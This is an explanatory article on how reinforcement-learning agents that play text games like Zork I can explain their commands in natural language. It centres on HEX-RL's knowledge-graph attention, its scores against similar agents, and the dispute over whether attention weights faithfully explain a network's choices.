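# Natural-language explanations of how agents play text-based games

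## What is there to explain when an agent plays a text game?

A text-based game, also known as interactive fiction, is a computer game in which the player reads descriptions of an imaginary world and types commands to act in it. The genre became popular in the early 1980s, above all through Infocom's *Zork I*, an underground treasure hunt. AI researchers now use such games to train agents, which are programs that choose the commands themselves and improve by trial and error. *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2021) traces the wider interest in this research to work from 2015. A trained agent outputs only a command at each turn, without a reason for it. A natural-language explanation is an attempt to give that reason in ordinary sentences.

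*Zork I* begins outside a white house with a boarded-up front door and a mailbox nearby. The command "open mailbox" reveals a leaflet. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) prints a longer excerpt, played by a trained agent called DRRN (Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network). The agent takes the leaflet, walks round the house, opens a window at the back and climbs in, which earns 10 points. In the living room it pushes a rug aside, opens the trap door under it, picks up a sword and a brass lantern and goes down, for another 25 points. The trap door crashes shut. It is pitch black, and the game warns that a grue, a monster that lurks in the dark, will probably eat the player. The agent lights the lantern, walks on to an art gallery and takes a painting for 4 points, then puts it down again on the next turn.

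Most of these actions look sensible, but dropping the painting doesn't, since the aim of the game is to collect treasure. The transcript contains no reason for what the agent does with either the painting or the lantern, but readers fill one in for the lantern without noticing.

### The game as a decision process

The usual formal description of a text game is the partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present action, and "partially observable" means that the player never sees the state itself. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, a toolkit for generating such games, define the process by seven parts:

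- The states, *S*. A state is the complete internal record of the game at one turn: where every object and character is and what condition it is in, including everything the player has yet to find.
- The transition probabilities, *T*, which give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the command. Most games leave little to chance, though *Zork I* has some random events.
- The actions, *A*: the words from which the player composes commands.
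- The observations, *Ω*: the texts that the player reads.
- The observation probabilities, *O*, which govern what part of the state the player gets to read after a command.
- The reward function, *R*, which attaches a number to an action in a state. Where a game keeps score, the points usually serve as the reward.
- The discount factor, *γ*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

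A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed. The goal of training is a policy that maximizes the expected value of Σ *γ*ᵗ*r*ₜ, where *r*ₜ is the reward at turn *t* and the factor *γ*ᵗ shrinks rewards more the later they arrive.

Partial observability makes an agent's commands harder to explain, because the reason for a command can lie in text that is no longer on the screen. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* that the living room in *Zork I* can look the same before and after the player has solved the puzzle of the dark place below, so a player can tell only from the game's history whether "go down" is a good idea. A player who needs the lantern may also have to remember where it is from a description several rooms back.

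### What training leaves behind

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that its choices earn more reward. *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay, 2015) was an early application of this method to text games. One part of its network turns the description on the screen into a list of numbers, and a second part scores the possible commands. Each score is a Q-value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes action *a* in state *s* and plays on from there. The Q-values start random. After each move, training nudges the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

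In the printed DRRN game, the agent is at the top of the cellar stairs with a sword and lantern when it gives "down" a Q-value of 31.94. The move earned 25 points, and the best command in the cellar then had a Q-value of 7.35. A discount factor of 0.9 fits these figures well, since 25 + 0.9 × 7.35 is about 31.6. In the gallery, "put down paintings" had a Q-value of 7.71 and "north" had 7.42. Any explanation that gives the agent a purpose for dropping the painting has to be based on that difference of 0.29.

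Other agents have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much more reward the agent will collect from the current state, whatever the next command. This estimate is the critic value, *V*(*s*). Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020) train their agent KG-A2C this way in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*. After each action, they compute its advantage, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), where *Q* is now the reward received plus the discounted critic value of the next state. Training makes the action more likely in that state if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also moves the critic's estimate *V*(*s*) towards *Q*(*s*, *a*).

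*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) uses the same method for HEX-RL, an agent whose design lets it attach to each command the stored facts that most influenced the choice. In one saved step of *Zork I*, HEX-RL is up a tree beside a bird's nest and its command is "take egg". The record gives a game score of 5 and a critic value of 5.7457. The critic value is the network's estimate of the discounted reward still to come, and it doesn't show whether the egg contributed to that estimate.

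Neither training method requires or stores reasons for the agent's actions. Training produces a large set of weights, which the network uses to compute estimates at each turn. Putting the policy into words means finding something in those numbers that can be described truthfully in a sentence.

### Jericho and the number of possible commands

Much of this research uses Jericho, an open-source framework that Hausknecht and colleagues built to connect learning agents with games written for people. Jericho passes the game's text to the agent and the agent's commands to the game, and it uses the score as reward. It can also save and restore a position, extract the words a game understands, and expose the "object tree", the game's internal record of where each object is. Hausknecht and colleagues class several of these aids as handicaps, meaning that they make the game easier for the agent, and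 ask researchers to report which ones their agents use.

Agents need this help because they could type so many different commands. A vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion (700⁴) four-word commands. Perhaps 100 million of those are grammatical, and perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. Jericho therefore offers templates, phrases such as "put _ in _" with at most two blanks. A typical game has around 200 templates, which allow about 98 million (200 × 700²) actions. *Zork I*, with 237 templates and 697 words, allows about 115 million. Jericho can also list the valid actions, the ones that change the game's state. It saves the position, tries each candidate command, checks the object tree for a change and restores the position.

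Asking why an agent chose a command usually means asking why it chose that command over the alternatives, which depend on the set-up. DRRN is given the list of valid actions, so in the printed game it chose among 4 to 19 commands at a time. KG-A2C fills in templates, mostly with objects it has already come across. Language-model agents, which use a large language model as the policy, generate the text of the command, as *Learning to Play Like Humans* (2025) notes.

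### The lamp

The lamp in *Zork I* is the standard example of what makes a sequence of actions hard to explain. *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020) draws the game's opening as a dependency graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each requirement to whatever it makes possible. To get through the cellar, the player must already have the lamp and light it, but the game gives no reward for picking it up. A player who goes down without it can't go back up to fetch it or move forward in the dark, which *Situated Language Learning via Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2021) calls an unwinnable state.

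When a program labels a photograph "dog", everything it used is in the photograph, so an explanation can at least point to the right patch of pixels. Peng and colleagues observe that most work on explanation concerns single predictions like this one. When an agent takes the lantern in the living room of *Zork I*, the relevant text is that a battery-powered brass lantern is on the trophy case. Pointing to those words tells a reader what the agent picked up but not why. The agent will need the lantern in the cellar, which it hasn't reached yet. The game is also long. The walkthrough that Hausknecht and colleagues use takes 400 steps, with about nine steps between rewards.

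In *Zork I*, the lamp is useful because the cellar is dark, but DRRN's Q-values only partly support the explanation that the agent took it for that reason. With the trap door open and the lamp still on its case, "down" had a Q-value of 24.94. Once the agent was carrying the lamp and the sword, the value was 31.94, so the estimates do seem to reflect that the descent goes better with equipment. But the agent got the lamp by typing "take all". The command for taking the lamp alone was also available, and its Q-value of 14.72 was the lowest of the ten options, perhaps because the agent had rarely tried it and the estimate was poor.

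HEX-RL also trains with a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward fifty steps away counts for 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of its full value. An explanation that ties an action to a reward that distant, with no points earned sooner, may describe a real link in the game that had almost no influence on training.

### Kinds of explanation

An immediate explanation accounts for one action using the facts that were relevant at that step. For example, an immediate explanation for taking a lantern might be "There is a lantern here and I can take it." A temporally extended explanation connects the action with earlier or later steps, as in "I took the lantern because I later went into a dark cellar." Both explain particular moves in a particular game. When classifying earlier research, Peng and colleagues call such explanations local, as opposed to global explanations, which describe how a policy behaves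 in general.

They also sort methods by where the explanation comes from. Built-in explanations draw on the same parts of the agent that produce the action. Post-hoc methods analyse a finished agent's behaviour from its records. HEX-RL combines the two. Its immediate explanations draw on the network that chooses the command, and its temporally extended ones come from a later analysis of a few hundred saved games. A built-in explanation can still be wrong, but it is more closely tied to the computation behind the action. A post-hoc account of the lamp is further from that computation, but it can include what later happened in the cellar.

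### Coherent, accurate, useful

An explanation can be coherent, accurate or useful, and these qualities are easy to confuse. It is coherent if its parts fit together and a reader can follow it. It is accurate, or faithful, if it identifies what produced the agent's choice. It is useful if it helps a person do something better, such as predict the agent's next move, follow its route or correct its mistakes. Peng and colleagues also discuss coherence and accuracy, but they measure both by asking people to rate the explanations, and these raters see the explanation and the game but not the agent's computation.

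*Zork I* describes the egg in the tree as large, fragile and encrusted with precious jewels. Suppose an agent types "take egg" and somebody invents this explanation: "I took the egg because it is covered in jewels, and treasure earns points." Both claims about the game are correct, and the explanation reads well.

Now suppose the agent is of a kind that Gu and colleagues describe from earlier work, whose designers replaced every piece of text, including commands, with a random code. The same text always gets the same code, but the codes carry no meaning, so the agent never sees "jewels" as a word. It can still memorise that answering a certain combination of codes with another code leads to points. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, it averages 35.5 points in *Zork I*, against 39.4 for the ordinary DRRN, which reads the words, but it does slightly better than DRRN over six games. If this agent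 takes the egg, the explanation that it did so because the egg is covered in jewels is false, since the meaning of "jewels" played no part in its choice.

The same sentence might be accurate for an agent that does read the words. Gu and colleagues also found that their own agent kept only 58% of its performance when they removed its text encoder and left it with codes for whole states, so wording can matter a good deal to how an agent plays. But the branch, the nest or the word "egg" might equally have determined the choice, and the sentence would read just as well.

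Usefulness is also distinct from the other two qualities. HEX-RL's own explanation for this step is "egg is interactable". Even if that fact weighed most in the network, it does little to explain why the agent chose the egg, since many things in the game are interactable. The invented sentence about jewels would serve a newcomer to *Zork I* quite well, whichever agent it came from, but it would mislead somebody trying to predict the code-reading agent. They would expect that agent to take the egg again after a small rewording of the description, when any rewording gives the agent a code it has not encountered before.

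## Why is this problem little studied?

At the end of their paper on HEX-RL, Peng and colleagues call explaining deep reinforcement learning policies in natural language "a sparsely studied problem". They repeat an "oft given reason" for this, which is that agents perform better when they don't also have to be explainable. They don't say who gives that reason, and they present their own agent as a counterexample.

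The worry is reasonable in principle. Requiring a policy to be readable by people leaves training with fewer candidates to choose from, and the best of them may earn less reward. Evidence from outside text games is mixed on how much this matters. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes researchers who write a whole policy as an equation and openly trade its complexity against its performance. But it also covers a study in which decision-tree policies performed well compared with an ordinary neural network.

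HEX-RL is less constrained than either of these. Its policy is still a neural network, and the design only requires part of the network's input to be a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples such as (egg, in, nest). Its temporally extended explanations can't lower its score because it produces them after training.

### HEX-RL's scores

Peng and colleagues compared HEX-RL with four other agents on nine Jericho games. All five learn by the same actor-critic method for 100,000 steps. LSTM-A2C uses only the game's text, while the others also keep a knowledge graph. KG-A2C fills its graph by fixed rules. SHA-KG, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games*, does the same but also splits the graph into parts and computes how much weight to give each one. Q\*BERT fills its graph by having a language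 model answer questions about the text, such as what the player is carrying. HEX-RL fills its graph as Q\*BERT does and weights it using a version of SHA-KG's method.

The table gives average scores over 100 games at the end of training, across five independent runs. The HEX-RL column is for the version with intrinsic motivation, an extra reward for discovering new facts about the game world.

| Game | Maximum | LSTM-A2C | KG-A2C | SHA-KG | Q\*BERT | HEX-RL |
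|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 350 | 27 | 34 | 33.6 | 35 | 30.2 |
| Library | 30 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 18 | 13.8 |
| Detective | 360 | 141 | 207.9 | 246.1 | 274 | 276.9 |
| Balances | 51 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Pentari | 70 | 50.4 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 50 | 44.7 |
| Ztuu | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Ludicorp | 150 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 18 | 17.6 |
| Deephome | 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
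| Temple | 35 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Mean share of maximum, average scores | | 22.6% | 27.3% | 27.2% | 30.8% | 28.2% |
| Mean share of maximum, best scores | | 25.9% | 30.8% | 33.1% | 34.9% | 35.8% |

Q\*BERT is the most useful comparison, because it builds its graph much as HEX-RL does but lacks the weighing of facts that HEX-RL's immediate explanations draw on. HEX-RL's average score is 2.6 percentage points lower, and nearly all of that gap comes from *Library* and *Pentari*. Peng and colleagues count one game in which HEX-RL is significantly better, two in which it is worse and six that are about level. This count may slightly favor HEX-RL, since Q\*BERT's average is more than a tenth higher in three games, *Library*, *Pentari* and *Zork I*. But they also give a standard deviation of 0.03 for both agents. That is probably a fraction of the maximum score, in which case the results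 vary by about three percentage points and the gap could be due to chance.

HEX-RL is 0.9 points ahead of Q\*BERT on best scores, but this deserves less weight because a single lucky game can set a best score. In *Zork I*, for example, HEX-RL's best score was 40 and its average was 30.2, while Q\*BERT's best and average were both 35.

HEX-RL clearly beats LSTM-A2C, the agent without a graph. Without the extra reward for new facts, HEX-RL averages 27.2%, level with KG-A2C and SHA-KG. So being explainable seems to have hurt its performance little or not at all compared with similar agents. This isn't very surprising, because researchers had brought knowledge graphs into text games to help agents play. Xu and colleagues note that a graph can keep track of things the player no longer sees and reduce the number of commands to consider. They wanted people to be able to interpret the inference behind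 SHA-KG's decisions, and they report that SHA-KG also outplayed earlier agents.

### Weak agents and unequal help

None of the agents in the table plays well. In *Deephome* they all score 1 point out of 300. In *Balances*, *Ztuu* and *Temple* they finish within half a point of each other, so the scores in almost half of the games don't distinguish an explainable agent from any other. *Library*, *Detective* and *Pentari* account for nearly three quarters of HEX-RL's 28.2%. Being explainable might make an agent play worse only when it has to carry out a long plan, and agents that never get far into a game wouldn't show this.

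The baseline figures are also less reliable than they appear. Xu and colleagues report a score of 308.0 for SHA-KG in *Detective*, but Peng and colleagues' adapted version averages 246.1. If the table used the higher figure, SHA-KG's overall average would slightly exceed HEX-RL's.

Agents that receive the list of valid actions are harder still to compare. In an appendix, Peng and colleagues give DRRN an average of 25.5% over the same nine games, which is lower than HEX-RL's. But DRRN has the list, while HEX-RL must assemble each command from a template and the objects in its graph. The two also learn differently, so the difference in score can't isolate the effect of explaining. HEX-RL does use the valid actions in training, to keep it from settling on one course too early. The appendix gives DRRN 24.6 points in *Zork I*, against 39.4 in Gu and colleagues' comparison. These two results for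 the same kind of agent differ by almost 15 points, more than the spread between all five agents in the *Zork I* row.

The scores are decent evidence that weak agents that already use a knowledge graph can explain their play with little loss of performance, but they are not evidence about strong agents. Belief in the trade-off could have discouraged researchers whether or not the trade-off is real. Peng and colleagues document that people give this reason, but that doesn't show it determined what anyone worked on.

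### What explanation research covers instead

Saulières counts 238 papers directly about explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning, with 2024 as the cut-off year. But the survey classifies only 13 works as explaining a sequence of actions, compared with 176 that explain a policy as a whole and 90 that explain single actions. (These add up to more than 238, partly because some works appear under more than one heading.) A temporally extended explanation of why an agent took the lamp in *Zork I* belongs in the sequence category.

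Saulières assumes that research on classifiers, such as programs that label photographs, set this pattern, since explanations there cover either one decision or the whole model. Peng and colleagues' remark about the focus on single predictions is consistent with this. Although the uneven numbers are documented, this account of their cause is an informed guess.

The popularity of Atari video games probably also drew researchers away from explanations in words. This is an inference, but the numbers are consistent with it. Of the 54 works that explain an action by the features of the situation that mattered most, 32 use saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the image that the agent sees. Most experiments with these maps use Atari games. The technique needs an image, so it doesn't transfer directly to an agent that reads text, and it produces a coloured picture rather than a sentence.

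Saulières sorts methods by what they explain and how, and the survey's main text gives no total for those that produce sentences. Judging by its short descriptions, about a dozen works offer explanations in natural language or in verbal form. This count is best treated as a minimum, because many descriptions omit what the user reads or sees. Several of the dozen fill in ready-made sentence templates.

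The survey's references don't include HEX-RL, though it appeared well before the cut-off and its title contains "explainable" and "reinforcement learning", two of Saulières's search terms. The omission suggests that researchers working on text games and those working on explaining agents don't read much of each other's work, although any survey of this size will miss papers.

### No record of the true reasons

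Training stores no reasons for an agent's actions, so researchers have nothing to compare a generated explanation with. According to Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, researchers can find out an agent's next action by running its policy. They can also know its overall goal, since they choose the reward it learns to maximize, and they can train several agents on different rewards to test whether people can tell the goals apart. But Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for finding an agent's "true" sub-goal, meaning what it is trying to achieve over the next handful of actions. Researchers may have to pick out situations by hand and give each one a label that fits the agent's behaviour.

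Most of what a reader would want to know about a text game is of this intermediate kind. Someone who knows *Zork I* could label the lamp step "get a light before going down to the cellar", but no record could show whether an agent had this sub-goal.

The lack of an evaluation method is documented, and it probably discouraged researchers, because a new technique is hard to defend when nobody can tell whether its output is right. But it can't be the only reason, since saliency maps face a similar difficulty and researchers have produced plenty of them.

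One approach is to collect explanations from people and train a model to imitate them. Saulières lists two papers by Ehsan and colleagues that do this, pairing each situation and action with an explanation from a user. This is presumably expensive for text games, because a single walkthrough can run to hundreds of commands, and an explanation of a puzzle in *Zork I* may not help with a puzzle about spells in *Balances*. This is an inference from the nature of the games, and without cost figures it is unclear how much of an obstacle the expense was.

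### Readers who don't know the game

Testing explanations on people is uncommon across the field. Saulières finds a user study in 55 of the 238 papers, or 23%. Gyevnar and Towers complain that work in this area "routinely does not consult humans". They add that researchers who do consult people often ask for opinions, such as how confident an explanation makes someone feel, without establishing whether it helped with a task.

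Such studies are harder to run with text games, because people can hardly judge an explanation of a move in a game they don't understand. Peng and colleagues recruited participants who were mostly new to these games. Before rating explanations of single steps, each participant had to read a description of the game, answer questions about it and play a demonstration game. For *Balances*, they had to recognize that the player finds scrolls and learns spells, but doesn't find murderers. Before rating explanations of whole sequences, participants read a full transcript and summarized it in under 100 words.

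Researchers outside text games can avoid much of this by choosing a simpler setting. *xSRL* (2024), which presents a method for explaining how agents deal with risk, deliberately used a navigation task that participants could understand without being distracted by learning the environment. The study recruited 270 people at a base rate of $1.50 each, plus 10 cents per correct answer. The base payments come to only $405, so paying participants needn't be a serious obstacle, at least for short tasks. The time it takes to learn a text game seems a more plausible obstacle. Peng and colleagues' preparations are documented, but the idea that the prospect of similar work deterred others is an inference.

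### Agents that write their own reasons

More recently, language-model agents may have made the problem look solved. Many of them write out a reason before each command, so researchers can get explanations in sentences without building a knowledge graph or analysing saved games. These explanations may not describe what produced the command, but having them probably makes researchers less likely to start on a system like HEX-RL.

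This is the most speculative of the reasons. It can't account for the shortage that Peng and colleagues described in 2021, before such agents were common. The rise of language models could also encourage more work on explanations. Gyevnar and Towers argue that explanations have become essential because more agents now rely on ever-larger networks trained with reinforcement learning.

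## How can an agent explain a single action?

At one point in the game *Library*, HEX-RL types "use key" and explains the command with "I have key. key is interactable." Both sentences restate triples from its knowledge graph. HEX-RL selects the triples by their attention weights, the numbers inside the network that set how strongly each part of the input counts in the next computation. This takes little extra computation because the network already computes these weights to play. One objection is that a part of the input can have a high weight without much affecting the output.

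### From game text to triples

HEX-RL and Q\*BERT both fill their graphs using the language model ALBERT. At every step, ALBERT receives the latest game text and a fixed set of questions about it. Ammanabrolu and colleagues list "What is my current location?", "What objects are around me?" and "What am I carrying?" as examples, plus a question about the attributes of each object. The agent takes the relation from the question and the related thing from the answer. For example, if ALBERT answers "egg" to "What am I carrying?", the agent stores (player, has, egg). It then merges the new triples with the graph from the previous step, so the graph accumulates what the agent has learned since the start of the game.

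ALBERT had already been trained to answer general questions about short passages. Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained it further on questions about text games. They produced these questions by running two agents through the games in Jericho, one that played perfectly and one that acted at random, and took the correct answers from the game engine. They left the test games, including *Zork I*, out of this training data, so ALBERT has to answer questions about *Zork I* from the on-screen text alone, and its answers can be wrong.

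Peng and colleagues divide the triples from the current step into four sub-graphs, which cover the attributes of objects, the objects the player has, the objects in the room, and locations. Their architecture diagram shows the player behind the white house in *Zork I*, carrying the egg. The attribute sub-graph records that the egg is openable and a treasure, and the inventory sub-graph records that the player has it. The room sub-graph lists the house, the window and the path, and the location sub-graph records that the forest is to the east.

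### From triples to a command

The network works with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so the agent first converts its graph into vectors using graph attention networks. These start with a vector for each node (an object, a place or an attribute) and mix it with the vectors of the nodes linked to it, using learned weights for the neighbours. The resulting vector for "egg" includes some information about the nodes linked to the egg. A recurrent network, which processes words in order, converts the four pieces of text: the room description, the game's response to the last command, the inventory and the last command itself.

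HEX-RL then combines text and graph in two stages, a design that it takes from SHA-KG. The equations below use simpler letters than the original. The first stage weighs the four pieces of text:

*K* = tanh(*W*₁*X* ⊕ (*W*₂*g* + *b*₁))

*α* = softmax(*W*₃*K* + *b*₂)

*q* = *g* + Σᵢ *α*ᵢ ⊙ *x*ᵢ

The second stage does the same with the four sub-graphs, using the result of the first:

*L* = tanh(*W*₄*Y* ⊕ (*W*₅*q* + *b*₃))

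*β* = softmax(*W*₆*L* + *b*₄)

*v* = *q* + Σⱼ *β*ⱼ ⊙ *y*ⱼ

The symbols have these meanings:

- *g* is the vector for the full knowledge graph.
- *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the vectors for the pieces of text, and *X* is a table with these vectors as its columns.
- *y*₁ to *y*₄ are the vectors for the sub-graphs, and *Y* is the table with these as its columns.
- *W*₁ to *W*₆ are tables of numbers, and *b*₁ to *b*₄ are lists of numbers. Training adjusts all of them.
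- ⊕ adds a vector to every column of a table. This is how the network compares each piece of text with the full graph, and later each sub-graph with *q*.
- tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. *K* and *L* are the intermediate results.
- softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.
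- *α* contains the weights on the text and *β* the weights on the sub-graphs. *α*ᵢ is the part of *α* that belongs to the *i*-th piece of text, and *β*ⱼ is the part of *β* that belongs to the *j*-th sub-graph.
- ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position. Peng and colleagues call it a dot product, but a dot product gives a single number, and the sum here has to be a vector as long as *q*.
- *q* is the summary of the full graph and the text. A further linear step adjusts its length before the second stage.
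- *v* is the final summary of the state, from which the agent chooses its command.

Xu and colleagues, who designed this mechanism for SHA-KG, explain that the network computes a separate set of weights for each position in the vectors. Each sub-graph therefore has one weight per position and can count heavily at one position and hardly at all at another.

Two more recurrent networks turn *v* into a command. The first picks a template, and the second fills in its blanks. A "graph mask" limits the second network to objects already in the full knowledge graph.

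### From weights to sentences

To explain the command, HEX-RL goes back to *β*. Peng and colleagues describe adding up the weights that belong to each node of a sub-graph and keeping the *k* nodes with the highest totals, together with the edges (the relations) attached to them. They don't give a value for *k*, but the explanations they print contain between one and three facts. Each sub-graph has its own sentence template:

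- (object, is, attribute) becomes "Object is attribute".
- (player, has, object) becomes "I have object".
- (object, in, location) becomes "Object is in location".
- (location 1, direction, location 2) becomes "location 1 is in the direction of location 2", as in "forest is in the north of house".

The printed examples also contain sentences such as "I am in the Kitchen now", which none of these templates produces.

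The equations don't define how this procedure assigns weights to individual nodes. Each sub-graph enters the equations as a single vector, so *β* has weights for positions in that vector but none for individual nodes. The explanations need separate weights for nodes such as "egg" and "tree". Peng and colleagues criticize SHA-KG for averaging attention over large portions of the graph, which leaves it unable to point to particular triples. The undefined step is what lets HEX-RL point to them, and this ability is its main advance over SHA-KG as an explainer.

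Even with a weight for every node, HEX-RL selects nodes and then reports triples that contain them. If "egg" has the highest total, HEX-RL can print "egg is interactable", but the weight is for the node "egg" and doesn't show whether being interactable mattered.

### The bottle and the egg

Peng and colleagues show seven of HEX-RL's single-step explanations beside those of a baseline, which quotes a piece of the game's text chosen using the text weights *α*. They present the first four as cases where HEX-RL does better and the last three as failures.

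| Game and command | Baseline | HEX-RL |
|---|---|---|
| *Zork I*, "go north" | You are facing the north side of a white house. | Trees is north of north of house. |
| *Zork I*, "open bottle" | On the table is an elongated brown sack, smelling of hot peppers. | I am in the Kitchen now. I have bottle. Bottle is interactable. |
| *Zork I*, "take egg" | In the birds nest is a large egg encrusted with precious jewels. | egg is interactable. |
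| *Library*, "use key" | The shelves are nearly bare. | I have key. key is interactable. |
| *Zork I*, "go up" | This is a path winding through a dimly lit forest. | tree is interactable. |
| *Library*, "go west" | The door out is to the north. | I am in the Rare Books now. |
| *Balances*, "go north" | You are carrying a cedarwood box. | I am in the near Hut now. |

For "open bottle", HEX-RL's explanation is more relevant than the baseline's. The baseline quotes a sentence about a sack of peppers, whose only connection to the bottle is that both are on the kitchen table. HEX-RL names the bottle and states that the player can do something with it.

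But one of the explanation's three facts appears to be false. The room description says the bottle is on the table, so the player doesn't have it. The most likely cause is that ALBERT answered "bottle" when asked what the player is carrying. The explanation could still be faithful. If (player, has, bottle) was in the graph and pushed the network towards opening the bottle, "I have bottle" would accurately report a false fact that influenced the action. It would also help someone debugging the agent find the error in its graph. A reader who knows only the game text would probably just rate the explanation lower.

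The egg is a harder case for HEX-RL, since the baseline's sentence mentions the jewels and HEX-RL's doesn't. HEX-RL's graph can represent a better reason, because the architecture diagram includes the attribute "treasure" for this same egg. Either ALBERT hadn't extracted that attribute when the agent was in the tree, or the selection step left it out. With "Egg is treasure", the same template would have produced a more convincing explanation, but a more accurate one only if that attribute had influenced the choice.

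The successful explanations for the bottle, the egg and the key all state that an object is present, or in hand, and that the player can interact with it. These conditions make a command possible, but they usually hold for several other commands as well. "I have key" explains why the agent could use the key in the rare books room, but not what the key opens or why the agent used it at that point. The explanation would read equally well if using the key there wasted a turn.

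### Moves and misread rooms

All three failures are movement commands. A command such as "take egg" names an object that must already be in the graph because of the graph mask, so HEX-RL can in principle always find a fact about it. "Go west" names no object, so the reason for it would have to be something in that direction, or something the agent wants but can't find in its current location, and the graph often contains neither.

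In the rare books room, the text mentions only one exit, to the north. HEX-RL types "go west" anyway and explains it with "I am in the Rare Books now", which would fit any command in that room. There may be no good reason for the move. Actor-critic agents usually choose commands at random according to learned probabilities, so a pointless move can result from chance. The four templates cannot express this, and HEX-RL prints its highest-weighted fact even when that fact is unrelated to the command.

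The *Balances* example combines an unhelpful fact with an extraction error. The room is called "Grasslands, near Hut", but HEX-RL extracted only "near Hut". The description mentions a faint path to the north, which would explain "go north" well. Peng and colleagues attribute most of the unsatisfactory explanations either to the reason not being among the kinds of fact that the agent extracts or to errors in the extraction. Their seven examples don't show how common either problem is.

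The line between success and failure is also less clear than the list suggests. "Tree is interactable" is listed as a failure for "go up", although the player needs a climbable tree there. The same paper's opening illustration uses almost the same explanation for the same command, adding that the agent is on the forest path, and presents it as a normal example of HEX-RL's output.

### The dispute over attention weights

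Peng and colleagues also claim that the facts HEX-RL cites are the ones that most influenced the agent's choice. They argue that training adjusts the whole network to maximize reward, so the weights reflect what the agent must focus on to get it. They report no experiment that checks this, and they cite neither side of a dispute that began in 2019 over the same inference.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should produce a different output.

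They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each input, and with the effect of deleting one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. For a recurrent network on film reviews, the average was 0.37 against gradients and about 0.3 against deletion. For posts about hockey and baseball, it was around 0.1. For a much simpler network, which doesn't mix information between words before weighing them, agreement with gradients was about 0.65 on both.

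Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. In one hostile film review, the network had put most of its weight on the word "waste" and given the review a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative. The score was still 0.01 with weights that emphasized "was" instead. They found such substitute weights for a large share of the texts. But in some medical records, a few words settled that a patient had diabetes, and moving the weights away from those words did change the output.

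Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the comparison with other measures. They reject the argument based on substitute weights because Jain and Wallace had used a numerical search to find substitutes for each text separately, and no trained network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one, so a second set of weights doesn't show that the first is meaningless.

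Wiegreffe and Pinter made the test stricter by training a second network to imitate the first one's outputs while keeping its weights as different as possible. On film reviews, the imitator classified as well as the original (0.905 against 0.902 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), and its weights were on average close to the maximum possible distance from the original's. They also gave the weights to a simple classifier that looks at each word in isolation. It scored 0.700 with the imitator's weights, 0.905 with the original's, and 0.863 with equal weights on all words. The imitator's weights were therefore much less informative, and the original weights had captured something real about which words matter.

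The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter also conclude that researchers should hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account of what a network did. They think it can still serve those who want a plausible explanation, and they cite Mark Riedl, who later helped create HEX-RL, for the view that a plausible justification of an action has value even if it isn't an accurate reconstruction. HEX-RL's explanations may well be plausible, but the claim about what "most influenced" the choice requires them to be faithful.

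Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test replaces a network's learned attention weights with equal ones. If the network performs just as well, they rule out using its attention as an explanation, since its performance didn't depend on it. The closest comparison for HEX-RL is with Q\*BERT, which doesn't weigh sub-graphs and had a slightly higher average score. This suggests that the weighing contributes little to HEX-RL's play, which casts doubt on using the weights to explain its actions. But the two agents differ in other ways, so an equal-weights version of HEX-RL would be a better test.

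### Later work on attention

The experiments in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) are closer to HEX-RL's design, since half of their networks also use attention at two levels, first over words and then over sentences. Serrano and Smith set the highest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classification changed. Across four collections of texts, 84% to 90% of classifications stayed the same both after this and after a randomly chosen sentence was removed instead. When only one of the two removals changed the classification, it was usually the removal of the top-weighted sentence, so the weights carried some information. But removing items in order of their gradients often changed the classification after fewer removals than removing them in order of attention.

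Serrano and Smith suspect that part of the problem arises before the weighing. A recurrent network spreads each word's information over the vectors of many others, so a high weight on a word's vector may not mean that word was important. When they removed this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients. HEX-RL's graph attention networks also mix information, though between linked nodes, so a high weight on "egg" could partly reflect the nest or the tree. This extrapolates from text classifiers to a game-playing agent. Serrano and Smith also warn that a changed decision is too coarse a signal when almost any disturbance would change the output, which may be the case when an agent chooses among millions of possible commands.

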